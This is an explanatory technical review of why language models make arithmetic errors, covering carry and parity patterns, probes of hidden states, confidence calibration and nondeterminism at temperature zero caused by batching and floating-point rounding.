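The formula fails because it predicts errors almost only near whole-number carry potentials. With the best-fitting noise level, σ = 0.13, it predicts a wrong carry about 0.01% of the time halfway between two whole numbers, but Qwen3.5-2B made errors across the whole range. The formula also assumes that the column's own total is correct, which is reasonable when adding three digits. In multiplication, that total is itself a sum of products and can be wrong before any carry is added.

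Carrying still seems to matter. At every size with enough carry-free problems to compare, accuracy fell as more columns produced a carry (40 × 22 has none, and 99 × 55 has three). Part of this decline may come from the digits themselves, since a product without carries needs small digits or zeros.

Most wrong answers were close to the right one. Qwen3.5-2B missed by 1.1% on average, or about 19 for a correct answer of 1692.

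### Wrong digits that stay odd or even

Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote, 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. For 47 × 36 = 1692, 1672 would be such an error, but 1682 would not. Random wrong digits would match 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

A general preference for even digits could produce this pattern, and it explains most of it in the units column. Three quarters of the products in the test end in an even digit, and the model's outputs also favor even digits. Based on that preference, Bolton and colleagues expected 79.1% of wrong units digits to match the correct digit in parity, and 89.8% did. In the tens column, only 54% of the correct digits are even, and the same calculation gives an expected match rate of about 44%.

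The pattern changes in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where 64% and 85% of the wrong digits, respectively, were off by one. An off-by-one error always changes the digit's parity. Bolton and colleagues attribute these errors to carries, but the samples are small because only the largest products reach those columns.

Parity may survive because it takes less information to compute. The tens digit of 47 × 36 is the last digit of the sum of 4 × 6, 7 × 3, and the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42. The first product is even, the second is odd, and the carry is even, so the tens digit must be odd. Apart from the carry, this calculation uses only whether each digit is odd or even. Getting the exact digit, 9, requires the value of every product.

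The periodic features in which models store numbers offer a related explanation. Parity and the remainder after division by 5 together determine a digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit with remainder 2. If the model computes the period-2 wave correctly but not the period-5 wave, a 7 can turn into 1, 3, 5 or 9 but not into an even digit. The period-2 wave also tolerates larger errors, because its two positions lie 180° apart, while neighboring positions on the period-5 circle are only 72° apart. An angle that is 50° off therefore changes the remainder but not the parity.

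Studies of other networks make this plausible. In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on web text, a linear probe scored 96 for parity and 85 for the last digit. Larger models store both almost perfectly, so they would have to lose the exact digit during the calculation. Bai and colleagues examined a small network that multiplies correctly and found its ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, and a separate direction in the hidden state separates the two. Bolton and colleagues didn't look at hidden states, so they offer the connection with periodic features as a hypothesis.

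The parity effect was weak or absent in the other models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may multiply so poorly that many of their digits are close to guesses. Tokenization is another possible reason, since Llama 3 groups digits into larger tokens and Qwen doesn't. But Gemma doesn't group them either, and separating the digits with spaces didn't produce the effect in Llama.

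Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. On products of two three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% right, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity. Differences in training seem a more likely cause, but nobody has tested that.

### What training settles on

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers, using examples that contained only the problem and the answer. The model got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. It learned the units, the tens and the leading digit first, then the hundreds, and never mastered the four digits in between. A twelve-layer network got stuck in the same way.

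In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found that transformers learning to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the product's digits from both ends inward. They argue that transformers first learn the simplest correlations in the training data. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit depends mostly on the leading ones. A middle digit depends on many input digits at once, so any one input digit is of little help in predicting it.

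The same pattern appears in a one-layer transformer that Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained on products of two five-digit numbers:

| Digit of the answer, from the left | Partial products in its column | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 (carry only) | 91.3% |
| 2nd | 1 | 39.9% |
| 3rd | 2 | 13.4% |
| 4th | 3 | 10.5% |
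| 5th | 4 | 9.9% |
| 6th | 5 | 9.5% |
| 7th | 4 | 10.5% |
| 8th | 3 | 12.3% |
| 9th | 2 | 32.6% |
| 10th | 1 | 100% |

Guessing gives 10%, so the network learned almost nothing about the middle of the answer. Qiu and colleagues then used multipliers with zeros in the middle, such as 30007. Multiplying by the 7 fills the right side of the answer and multiplying by the 30000 fills the left, so the two products overlap in only two columns. The network got the digits in those columns right 40.2% and 28.6% of the time, and every other digit at least 85% of the time. It could multiply by a single digit but often failed where it had to add the results.

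Two changes to training got Bai and colleagues' small network past this point. In the first, called implicit chain of thought, the training examples initially included written working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. By then the network had learned to do the steps internally, and it got all 1,000 test problems right.

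In this network, attention heads in the first layer each pick out a pair of digits to multiply and store the result at an earlier token position. Heads in the second layer then collect the stored results required for the current column. The network trained only on answers showed no such arrangement, and changing an early digit of a factor didn't affect the middle digits of its answer as it should have.

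For the second change, Bai and colleagues used no written working and instead added a training target that rewarded two attention heads for encoding the running sum tₖ in a form a linear probe could read. This sum determines both the digit and the carry. With the added target, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy by adding layers and having the network write the answer from right to left, so that each carry was available for the next column. More layers alone gave 79.1%, and reversing the digits alone gave 0%. Bai and colleagues' twelve-layer network also wrote its digits from right to left, yet it failed. The amount of data may account for the difference. Bai and colleagues used 80,800 training examples, while Qiu and colleagues' standard training run used as many as 320,000. No experiment has isolated the cause, but the failure evidently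 depends on how the network is trained as well as on its architecture.

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, where a digit of the answer depends on input digits many positions away. But Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from writing the problem as a line of text. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbors. The network trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (over 1,200 decimal digits).

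The grid already contains every partial product, so this network only has to add and carry. It also rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors before they build up. A transformer doesn't round its hidden states this way between layers. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grid learned the single step perfectly, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they repeated it on larger grids.

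### The claim that transformers cannot compose steps

Multiplication was also a main piece of evidence in an early argument about the limits of language models. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones.

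From this and two other tasks, they concluded that transformers match fragments of calculations seen in training instead of applying general rules, and may be inherently limited in combining many steps. As evidence, they showed that the intermediate calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong ones. They also argued mathematically that errors accumulate over many steps. If each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, the chance that all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 37% for ε = 0.01 and n = 100.

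The frequency evidence is only a correlation, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't see the models' activations. Bai and colleagues could see the activations of their network, which had trained on about one in a thousand of the possible four-digit problems. It solved new ones by composing steps, gathering the right partial products for each column. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) reports that transformers with at least two layers and two attention heads could also combine pieces of knowledge that had appeared only separately in training. The mathematical argument holds only if the error rate per step stays above zero and errors rarely get repaired, and Wei's network shows that a learned procedure can avoid both conditions.

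The finding that models fail on problems larger than those in training has held up better. The successful transformers of Bai et al. and Qiu et al. worked on numbers of one fixed length, and Kasliwal's model solved no problems when the numbers had one more digit than in training.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later made this limit more precise with a theorem about an idealized transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. To multiply, such a transformer must write out intermediate steps, and the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of digits. Real attention heads can average over many positions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But Amiri and colleagues point out that transformers have trouble learning any function whose result can change when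 almost any single input symbol changes, and multiplication is such a function.

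## Correct results inside the network and wrong answers outside it

A network can compute a correct result and still write a wrong answer. When Llama 3.1 8B answered Feucht and colleagues' calendar questions with the wrong month, its hidden states often held the correct total. If ordinary calculations fail in the same way, reading the hidden states could reveal errors that aren't apparent from the written answer.

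### Where a correct result disappears

The wave code for numbers changes little between a model's middle layers, so researchers can follow a result through the network. Štefánik and colleagues refined the wave-based probe so that each of its components is a single sine wave with a learned period, height and starting point. In six models, a probe trained on every layer except one middle layer read the numbers in that layer almost perfectly. Different models share the same periods, and numbers whose embeddings lie close together in one model also tend to lie close together in the others.

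To locate errors, researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B prompts such as "The result of 84 / 7 is" and trained a probe for each layer to read the correct result. They counted a layer as breaking the result if its probe was wrong and the previous layer's probe was correct. Suppose the model writes 14, and the probes at five successive layers read 9, 12, 12, 14 and 14. The correct answer, 12, appears at the second layer, and the fourth breaks it.

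They also counted how often the probe of at least one layer read the correct result:

| Operation | Correct answers | Result readable when the answer was wrong | Result readable when the answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | (no errors) | 98.6% |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 99.97% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 73.9% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% |

The probes found the correct result in 94% of one model's division errors, and that model got almost every division wrong. In multiplication, which the model usually got right, the probes found the correct result in only about a quarter of the errors.

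The test is also easy to pass, because a correct reading from any of the model's 28 layers counts as a hit. If each layer's probe had a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one would be right 95% of the time. The probes are not independent, since neighboring layers hold similar states, but the 94% probably includes some hits by chance. In division, the probes found the correct result equally often whether the model's answer was right or wrong, so a hit did not help detect errors.

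Removing layers provides better evidence. Štefánik and colleagues ran the model without each of the three layers that broke the most results, one at a time. In multiplication, removing layer 4 raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, and the other two removals didn't help. In division, each removal eliminated between 27% and 64% of the errors, so accuracy must have risen from 5.9% to between 31% and 66%. This suggests that the complete model often failed to write quotients it could compute. But removing a layer changes the input to every later layer, so the improvement doesn't prove that the missing layer had been overwriting a correct result. Štefánik and colleagues add that their probes found very few correct results in the lower layers, which limits the method.

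In another intervention, the researchers pushed the hidden states for problems the models had answered incorrectly toward the wave pattern of the correct answer. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors across three models. Because the researchers supplied the correct answer, the experiment shows that the later layers respond to the wave code, but not that the network already held the right number.

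### Probes that flag wrong sums

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to detect errors just before the model writes them. They used Gemma 2 2B and sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of nearly 320,000 sums wrong, or about 1%. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, so the researchers focused on that digit. They trained probes on 70% of a set of 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, and tested the probes on the rest.

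All the probes used the hidden state at the equals sign. One was trained to predict the digit the model was about to write, and another to predict the correct digit. In the last few layers, both kinds were right about nine times in ten, except for simple linear probes, which failed at both tasks. A disagreement between the two probes signals an error. Sun and colleagues also trained single probes to predict whether the answer would be right. Most of these were more than 90% accurate, and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

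In normal use, such a detector would mostly raise false alarms, because the model makes few errors. Suppose the detector catches 95% of wrong sums and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. Of 10,000 sums, about 104 are wrong. The detector would flag 99 of those and 495 of the 9,896 correct sums, so five out of six flagged sums would be correct.

The balanced test set also allows a simpler explanation for the high accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B made most of its errors when the tens digits added up to 9, which happens in about one random sum in ten. If the errors here followed the same pattern, a detector could reach roughly 95% accuracy by flagging every such sum, since it would catch nearly all the errors and wrongly flag one correct sum in ten.

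The same selection could help the probe for the correct digit. When the model gets half the sums in a set wrong, a hidden state that only slightly favors a 5 over a 4 will often come from a sum whose correct digit is 4. The probe could then learn to pick the digit that the model ranked a close second. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors only with guessing, which doesn't rule this out.

They next tested the detectors on step-by-step solutions. They took addition-only word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones. The model had to write each step as an equation. In one problem, a baker has 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour. Gemma wrote 771 + 611 + 505 = 1987, which is 100 too much. The tens and units in that step add up to 87, just short of the 100 needed to carry a 1 into the hundreds. Gemma then correctly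 added 758 to 1987, so its final answer was 2745 instead of 2645.

Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85% accurate on such steps, nearly as good as detectors trained on the steps themselves. When the model wrote its working freely instead of as equations, the best detector was 72% accurate.

Finally, Sun and colleagues had the model redo flagged steps. Getting the model to fix errors was much harder than finding them. The detector had flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. After each flagged equation, they added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and repeated the left side of the equation for the model to complete. The two most effective remarks each corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Telling the model that the step was definitely wrong corrected 16 and made one correct step wrong.

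### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

As in other probing studies, the probes may do some of the arithmetic themselves, and the network may not use the information they extract.

Sun and colleagues tested whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe able to add should have found the sum there too. But the probes for the sum succeeded only in much later layers. A probe is also unlikely to have learned addition from scratch from only 560 training sums. However, the later layers may contain nearly finished parts, such as a column's total and an estimate of the carry, that a probe only has to combine, as the correction method of Wen and colleagues did deliberately. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that their probes probably refine partial, noisy information about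 the result.

A probe can also be more accurate than the model it reads because only the probe was trained on the task. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pick the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² and 580). The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while linear probes on their hidden states were right 94% to 99% of the time. The probes had been trained on many of these comparisons, but the models were given only one example in the prompt. After the researchers trained the models on the task too, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%.

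In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of two to four calculations and trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to tell the altered chains from the originals. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen altered chain as more likely to be altered than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored above 0.98 for all five models tested. The same probes scored only near 0.5 at predicting which altered chains would end in a wrong answer and which the model would recover from.

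Some interventions show that networks use the numbers they store. Zhu and colleagues changed models' answers by adding vectors along the directions in which the models store numbers. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) replaces the final hidden state of one addition problem with that of a second and counts a success only if the model writes the second problem's sum. Both experiments address the worry that stored numbers go unused in normal operation. But the Llama-3 experiment includes only problems that the model already solves, so it can't show whether a correct result goes unused when the model fails.

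*The Validation Gap* (2025) reports that models asked to find a mistake in a worked solution do recompute the sum, but they check the written result in the middle layers, before the recomputed one is fully available. When the researchers added the hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, taken at the position of the result, the model detected errors much more often. The model had evidently computed the correct result in a usable form, but too late for the check. However, it was checking a solution in the prompt, not making its own mistake.

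Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, traced which features of Llama 3.1 8B influenced each step of its working. They used the traces to find features linked to mistakes, and corrected faulty steps by changing individual features. Naganna and colleagues had also repaired failed sums by copying in neuron activations from successful runs. Both results show that particular activations cause errors, but not that the failed run already contained the right answer, since the correction came from outside that run.

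An intervention can also be inconclusive. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probes read a model's eventual answer from its unfinished working, and the researchers tried to change that answer by shifting the hidden states. They first tested the shift at the point where the model writes the answer, where it should have worked. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information the probes had read.

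### Confidence in numerical answers

Most users can't see hidden states, but some services report the probability of each token. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Among all answers with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. Written as a formula, for every score p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Researchers usually test this by sorting answers into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

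ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a score of 0.9 and gets half of them right, and gives 40 answers a score of 0.6 and gets 60% of those right. The gaps are 0.4 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help to find errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its overall accuracy. If it gets 70% of problems right and reports 0.7 every time, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers get the same score. Measuring how well scores separate the two requires a metric such as AUROC.

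Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured calibration for five models that wrote out their reasoning before a numerical answer. One way to score an answer is to average the probabilities of its own tokens. Another is to take the geometric mean over every token in the response, including the reasoning. The results for GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, were:

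| Model | Correct answers | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.256 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.128 |

In every row, the accuracy and the ECE for the answer tokens add up to between 96% and 100%, as they would if the models gave their answer tokens nearly full probability on almost every problem, right or wrong. By the time a model writes its final answer, the number is usually already in its working and only has to be copied. The high probability shows that the answer matches the working, which may itself be wrong.

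Token probabilities in the working are more informative. Ma and colleagues found that the average token probability tended to rise during responses with a correct answer and fall during the others. The difference was small at any one token but built up over the response.

Researchers can also correct the scores afterward, using problems with known answers. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the accuracy observed at similar scores, which can create ties but otherwise keeps the answers in order. It reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, and as few as 50 labeled examples often gave a large improvement. But when Ma and colleagues fitted a correction to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems, the ECE rose by 0.458. And because the method keeps the order, if the original scores don't distinguish right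 answers from wrong ones, the corrected scores won't either.

Another approach, which needs more computation, switches off random parts of the network in repeated passes and measures how much the probabilities of the answer tokens vary. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.152 without any later correction. It took about five passes per answer, and the researchers had to tune it for each model and set of problems.

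Asking a model how sure it is hasn't proved reliable either. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence took only two values, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of four competing answers to the same question. Only one could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between 135% and 243% when a user had supplied the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own.

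Models are also overconfident when they give ranges for estimates. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time, but on average the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models gave 95% ranges for statistics on subjects such as health and jobs. The ranges contained the true value in 9% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, and more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. These questions test knowledge and estimation more than arithmetic, so the percentages don't apply to sums.

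Studies differ on whether token probabilities or stated confidence is the better guide to whether an answer is correct. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare the two, even for the same answers.

Models aren't always overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence by sampling several answers to a question and counting how often they agreed. Models that had only learned to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Further training to follow instructions or written reasoning could spoil this calibration. On GSM8K, reasoning made the models underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it had only a small lead over the others.

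### Narrow margins and confident errors

In the flour problem, the model's probabilities might have given a warning in the first step, but they couldn't in the second. The correct sum in the first step was 1887, but Gemma wrote 1987. The digits to the right of the hundreds place brought the sum close to a carry, so the margin between the 8 and the 9 may have been narrow. If the 9 led by 0.4, as in the invented example at the beginning, the probabilities would have been about 60% and 40%, and anyone who could see them would have had reason to check the step. In the second step, Gemma correctly added 1987 and 758 to get 2745. It could therefore have given a high probability to every digit of its final answer, even though the answer to the problem was wrong.

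It therefore makes sense to look for the least certain token in the working as well as in the answer. Ma and colleagues found support for this on GSMHard, where the geometric mean usually gave a better calibrated score than the ordinary average, which a single unlikely token lowers less. But Goel and colleagues tested six signals, including the lowest token probability and the average gap between the top two tokens, and found that they gave little warning of planted errors. Such errors are hard to detect this way because the model didn't choose the wrong number itself, so it had no narrow margin at that point.

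A wrong digit that the model itself ranks first can also lead by a wide margin. If the network's estimate of a carry is far enough off, the wrong digit's logit might lead by 5 instead of 0.4. With only two candidates, its probability would then be 99.3%, the same as for a correct digit with that lead. A program that uses only the output probabilities can't distinguish the two, whether it samples or always picks the top token.

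Measurements by Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues suggest that such errors are common. When they ranked Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic steps by the model's highest token probability, the AUROC for finding wrong steps was only 0.62. Ordinary probes scored 0.54, though they used an average over the whole step, whereas Sun and colleagues used the hidden state at the equals sign. The method based on traces of influential features reached 0.92, so the network's internal activity contained signs of many errors that did not show in the output probabilities. But to catch 95% of the wrong steps, this method also had to flag 37% of the correct ones, and the researchers consider it too slow for routine checking.

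## Rounding, batching and repeated runs at temperature zero

In *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B solved the same geometry problem twice at temperature zero, with the same prompt, weights and random seed. The problem asks for the sum of two angles, which is 180 degrees. The model answered 180 the first time and 120 the second. The two solutions were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged in the middle of a sentence.

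The prompt and the weights were unchanged, so the numerical conditions of the calculation must have differed between the runs. Users usually can't see or control these conditions.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store a network's numbers with a limited number of significant digits. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps a little over two decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can hold is 1.0078125, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two. An example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, adds the same three numbers in two orders:

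(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078125

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to 0.0043, just enough to round up. In the second, each is too small to change the 1. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same result in both orders here because its steps are 65,536 times finer. FP32 still rounds, so order can affect its results, but much less.

Each logit is the result of many sums with thousands of terms. If the computer adds those terms in a different order, the logit can change slightly.

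### How other people's requests change the order

Language models mostly run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results matched to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that repeated runs differ because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Kernels, the programs that do these calculations, can split a sum among cores and still combine the parts in a fixed order.

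The order in which terms are added changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add up the partial results. The number of people using the service affects the batch size and therefore how the terms are grouped, which shifts the logits slightly.

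If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. But a user controls only one of those requests, so the result can seem random to them even though no step involves chance.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

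The researchers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the terms for a request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. For example, an ordinary attention kernel might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts the next. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256, with a shorter last part. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

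The fixed order made the server slower. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic versions. *CoRun* (2026) avoids part of this slowdown by padding batches so that the kernels always process the same shapes. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant software.

Xu and colleagues checked how much batching contributed to their results. When they ran 200 mathematics problems through Qwen3-8B twice with 64 requests in progress at once, 16 problems changed between right and wrong, compared with 4 when they sent one request at a time. The remaining changes may come from other customers' requests on the same servers, which the researchers couldn't control.

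A server can also give different answers to the same prompt when it handles only one request at a time. Most servers keep the attention keys and values from earlier prompts and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text. The reused values may have been summed in a different order from freshly computed ones. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared reused and fresh values using greedy decoding and a batch size of one. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. With reuse turned on, the written solution changed for 3.5% of school mathematics problems in a 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, and for more than 40% in versions with weights compressed to eight bits or fewer.

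Batch-invariant kernels alone may therefore not be enough. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the kernels, the scheduler that groups requests and the store of reused values all have to be consistent, because a fixed order of addition can't compensate for different inputs.

### When a shift can change the chosen token

A small shift in the logits matters only if it changes which one is highest. Suppose that no logit moves by more than τ. Let a be the token with the highest logit and b any other token, and write z for the original logits and z′ for the shifted ones. In the worst case, a's logit falls by τ while b's rises by τ, so

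z′ₐ − z′_b ≥ (zₐ − τ) − (z_b + τ) = (zₐ − z_b) − 2τ

The difference zₐ − z_b is at least the margin. If the margin exceeds 2τ, the right-hand side is positive for every rival, so greedy decoding must choose the same token.

In the invented example from the beginning, the wrong 9 had a logit of 5.0 and the correct 8 had 4.6, a margin of 0.4. If no logit moves by more than 0.1, the 9 still leads by at least 0.2. If logits can move by 0.25, the 9 might fall to 4.75 and the 8 rise to 4.85, and the model would write the correct digit by luck. The token can stay the same even when the margin is below 2τ, because the two logits rarely move by the full amount in opposite directions.

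*Same Request, Different Answer* shows how strongly the outcome depends on the margin. The counts below come from a four-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B working through tasks with software tools. They cover only positions where the fresh and reused calculations had the same preceding text:

| Margin in the fresh calculation | Tokens | Tokens that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
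| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly 90% of the tokens had a margin above 3, and none of them changed. A wrong digit with a margin of 5 would therefore almost certainly appear on every run, just as a correct one would.

### One changed token redirects the rest

Batching rarely changes any given token. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the output of requests processed in larger batches with a deterministic reference. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, depending on the model and benchmark, counting only up to the first change in each text. In four of the five models, the replacement was always among the top three candidates.

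They stopped at the first change because each chosen token becomes part of the prompt, so after a change the two runs continue from different texts. In the geometry problem, one run then added the angles of a quadrilateral and got 180 after 840 tokens. The other followed a chain of triangles, assumed without justification that one of them had two equal sides, and got 120 after 1,595 tokens.

Even a low rate of change per token affects most long texts. On competition mathematics problems, 0.48% of Llama 3.1 8B's tokens changed. If such changes were independent and equally likely at every token, the chance of at least one would be about 5% in 10 tokens, 38% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. A short numerical answer therefore has far fewer chances to change than a long written solution, unless two candidates for one of its digits have almost equal probability.

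Tasks with several rounds give repeated runs more chances to differ. In the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, reusing stored values changed few answers to single requests, but it changed the output in 37.4% of tasks where the model made about ten requests in a row. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation between repeated evaluations of multi-round systems, and sometimes increased it. When Dai and Fan repeated their counting test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they could set to temperature zero, gave the same answer no more often than the other nine models did.

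### The same model on twelve settings

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. This gave twelve settings. They then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems:

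| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's scores varied by only about one point.

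The solutions varied much more than the scores. In BF16, the first model in the table wrote different solutions under different settings for more than 90% of the MATH500 problems. In FP32, it did so for 2.2%. Many of the changed solutions must still have been graded the same, or the changes from right to wrong and wrong to right must have largely canceled out.

The two DeepSeek models write long reasoning before they answer. This test allowed them up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models. They also often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another setting "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

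FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the solutions differed between settings.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, looked at single tokens instead of scores. They ran a small Qwen2.5 model on each text alone and in batches of 32, and compared its top token at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps three more binary digits of precision than BF16, which makes its steps eight times finer. As expected, the smallest shift in the margin was exactly eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16.

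Their measurements also show that a test can miss the problem if it covers only some text lengths or batch sizes. With texts of 512 tokens, batching made no difference for a related model at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, batches of 32 made no difference, but batches of 8 or 16 shifted more than half of the margins. The kernels apparently happened to use the same order of addition for some sizes and not for others.

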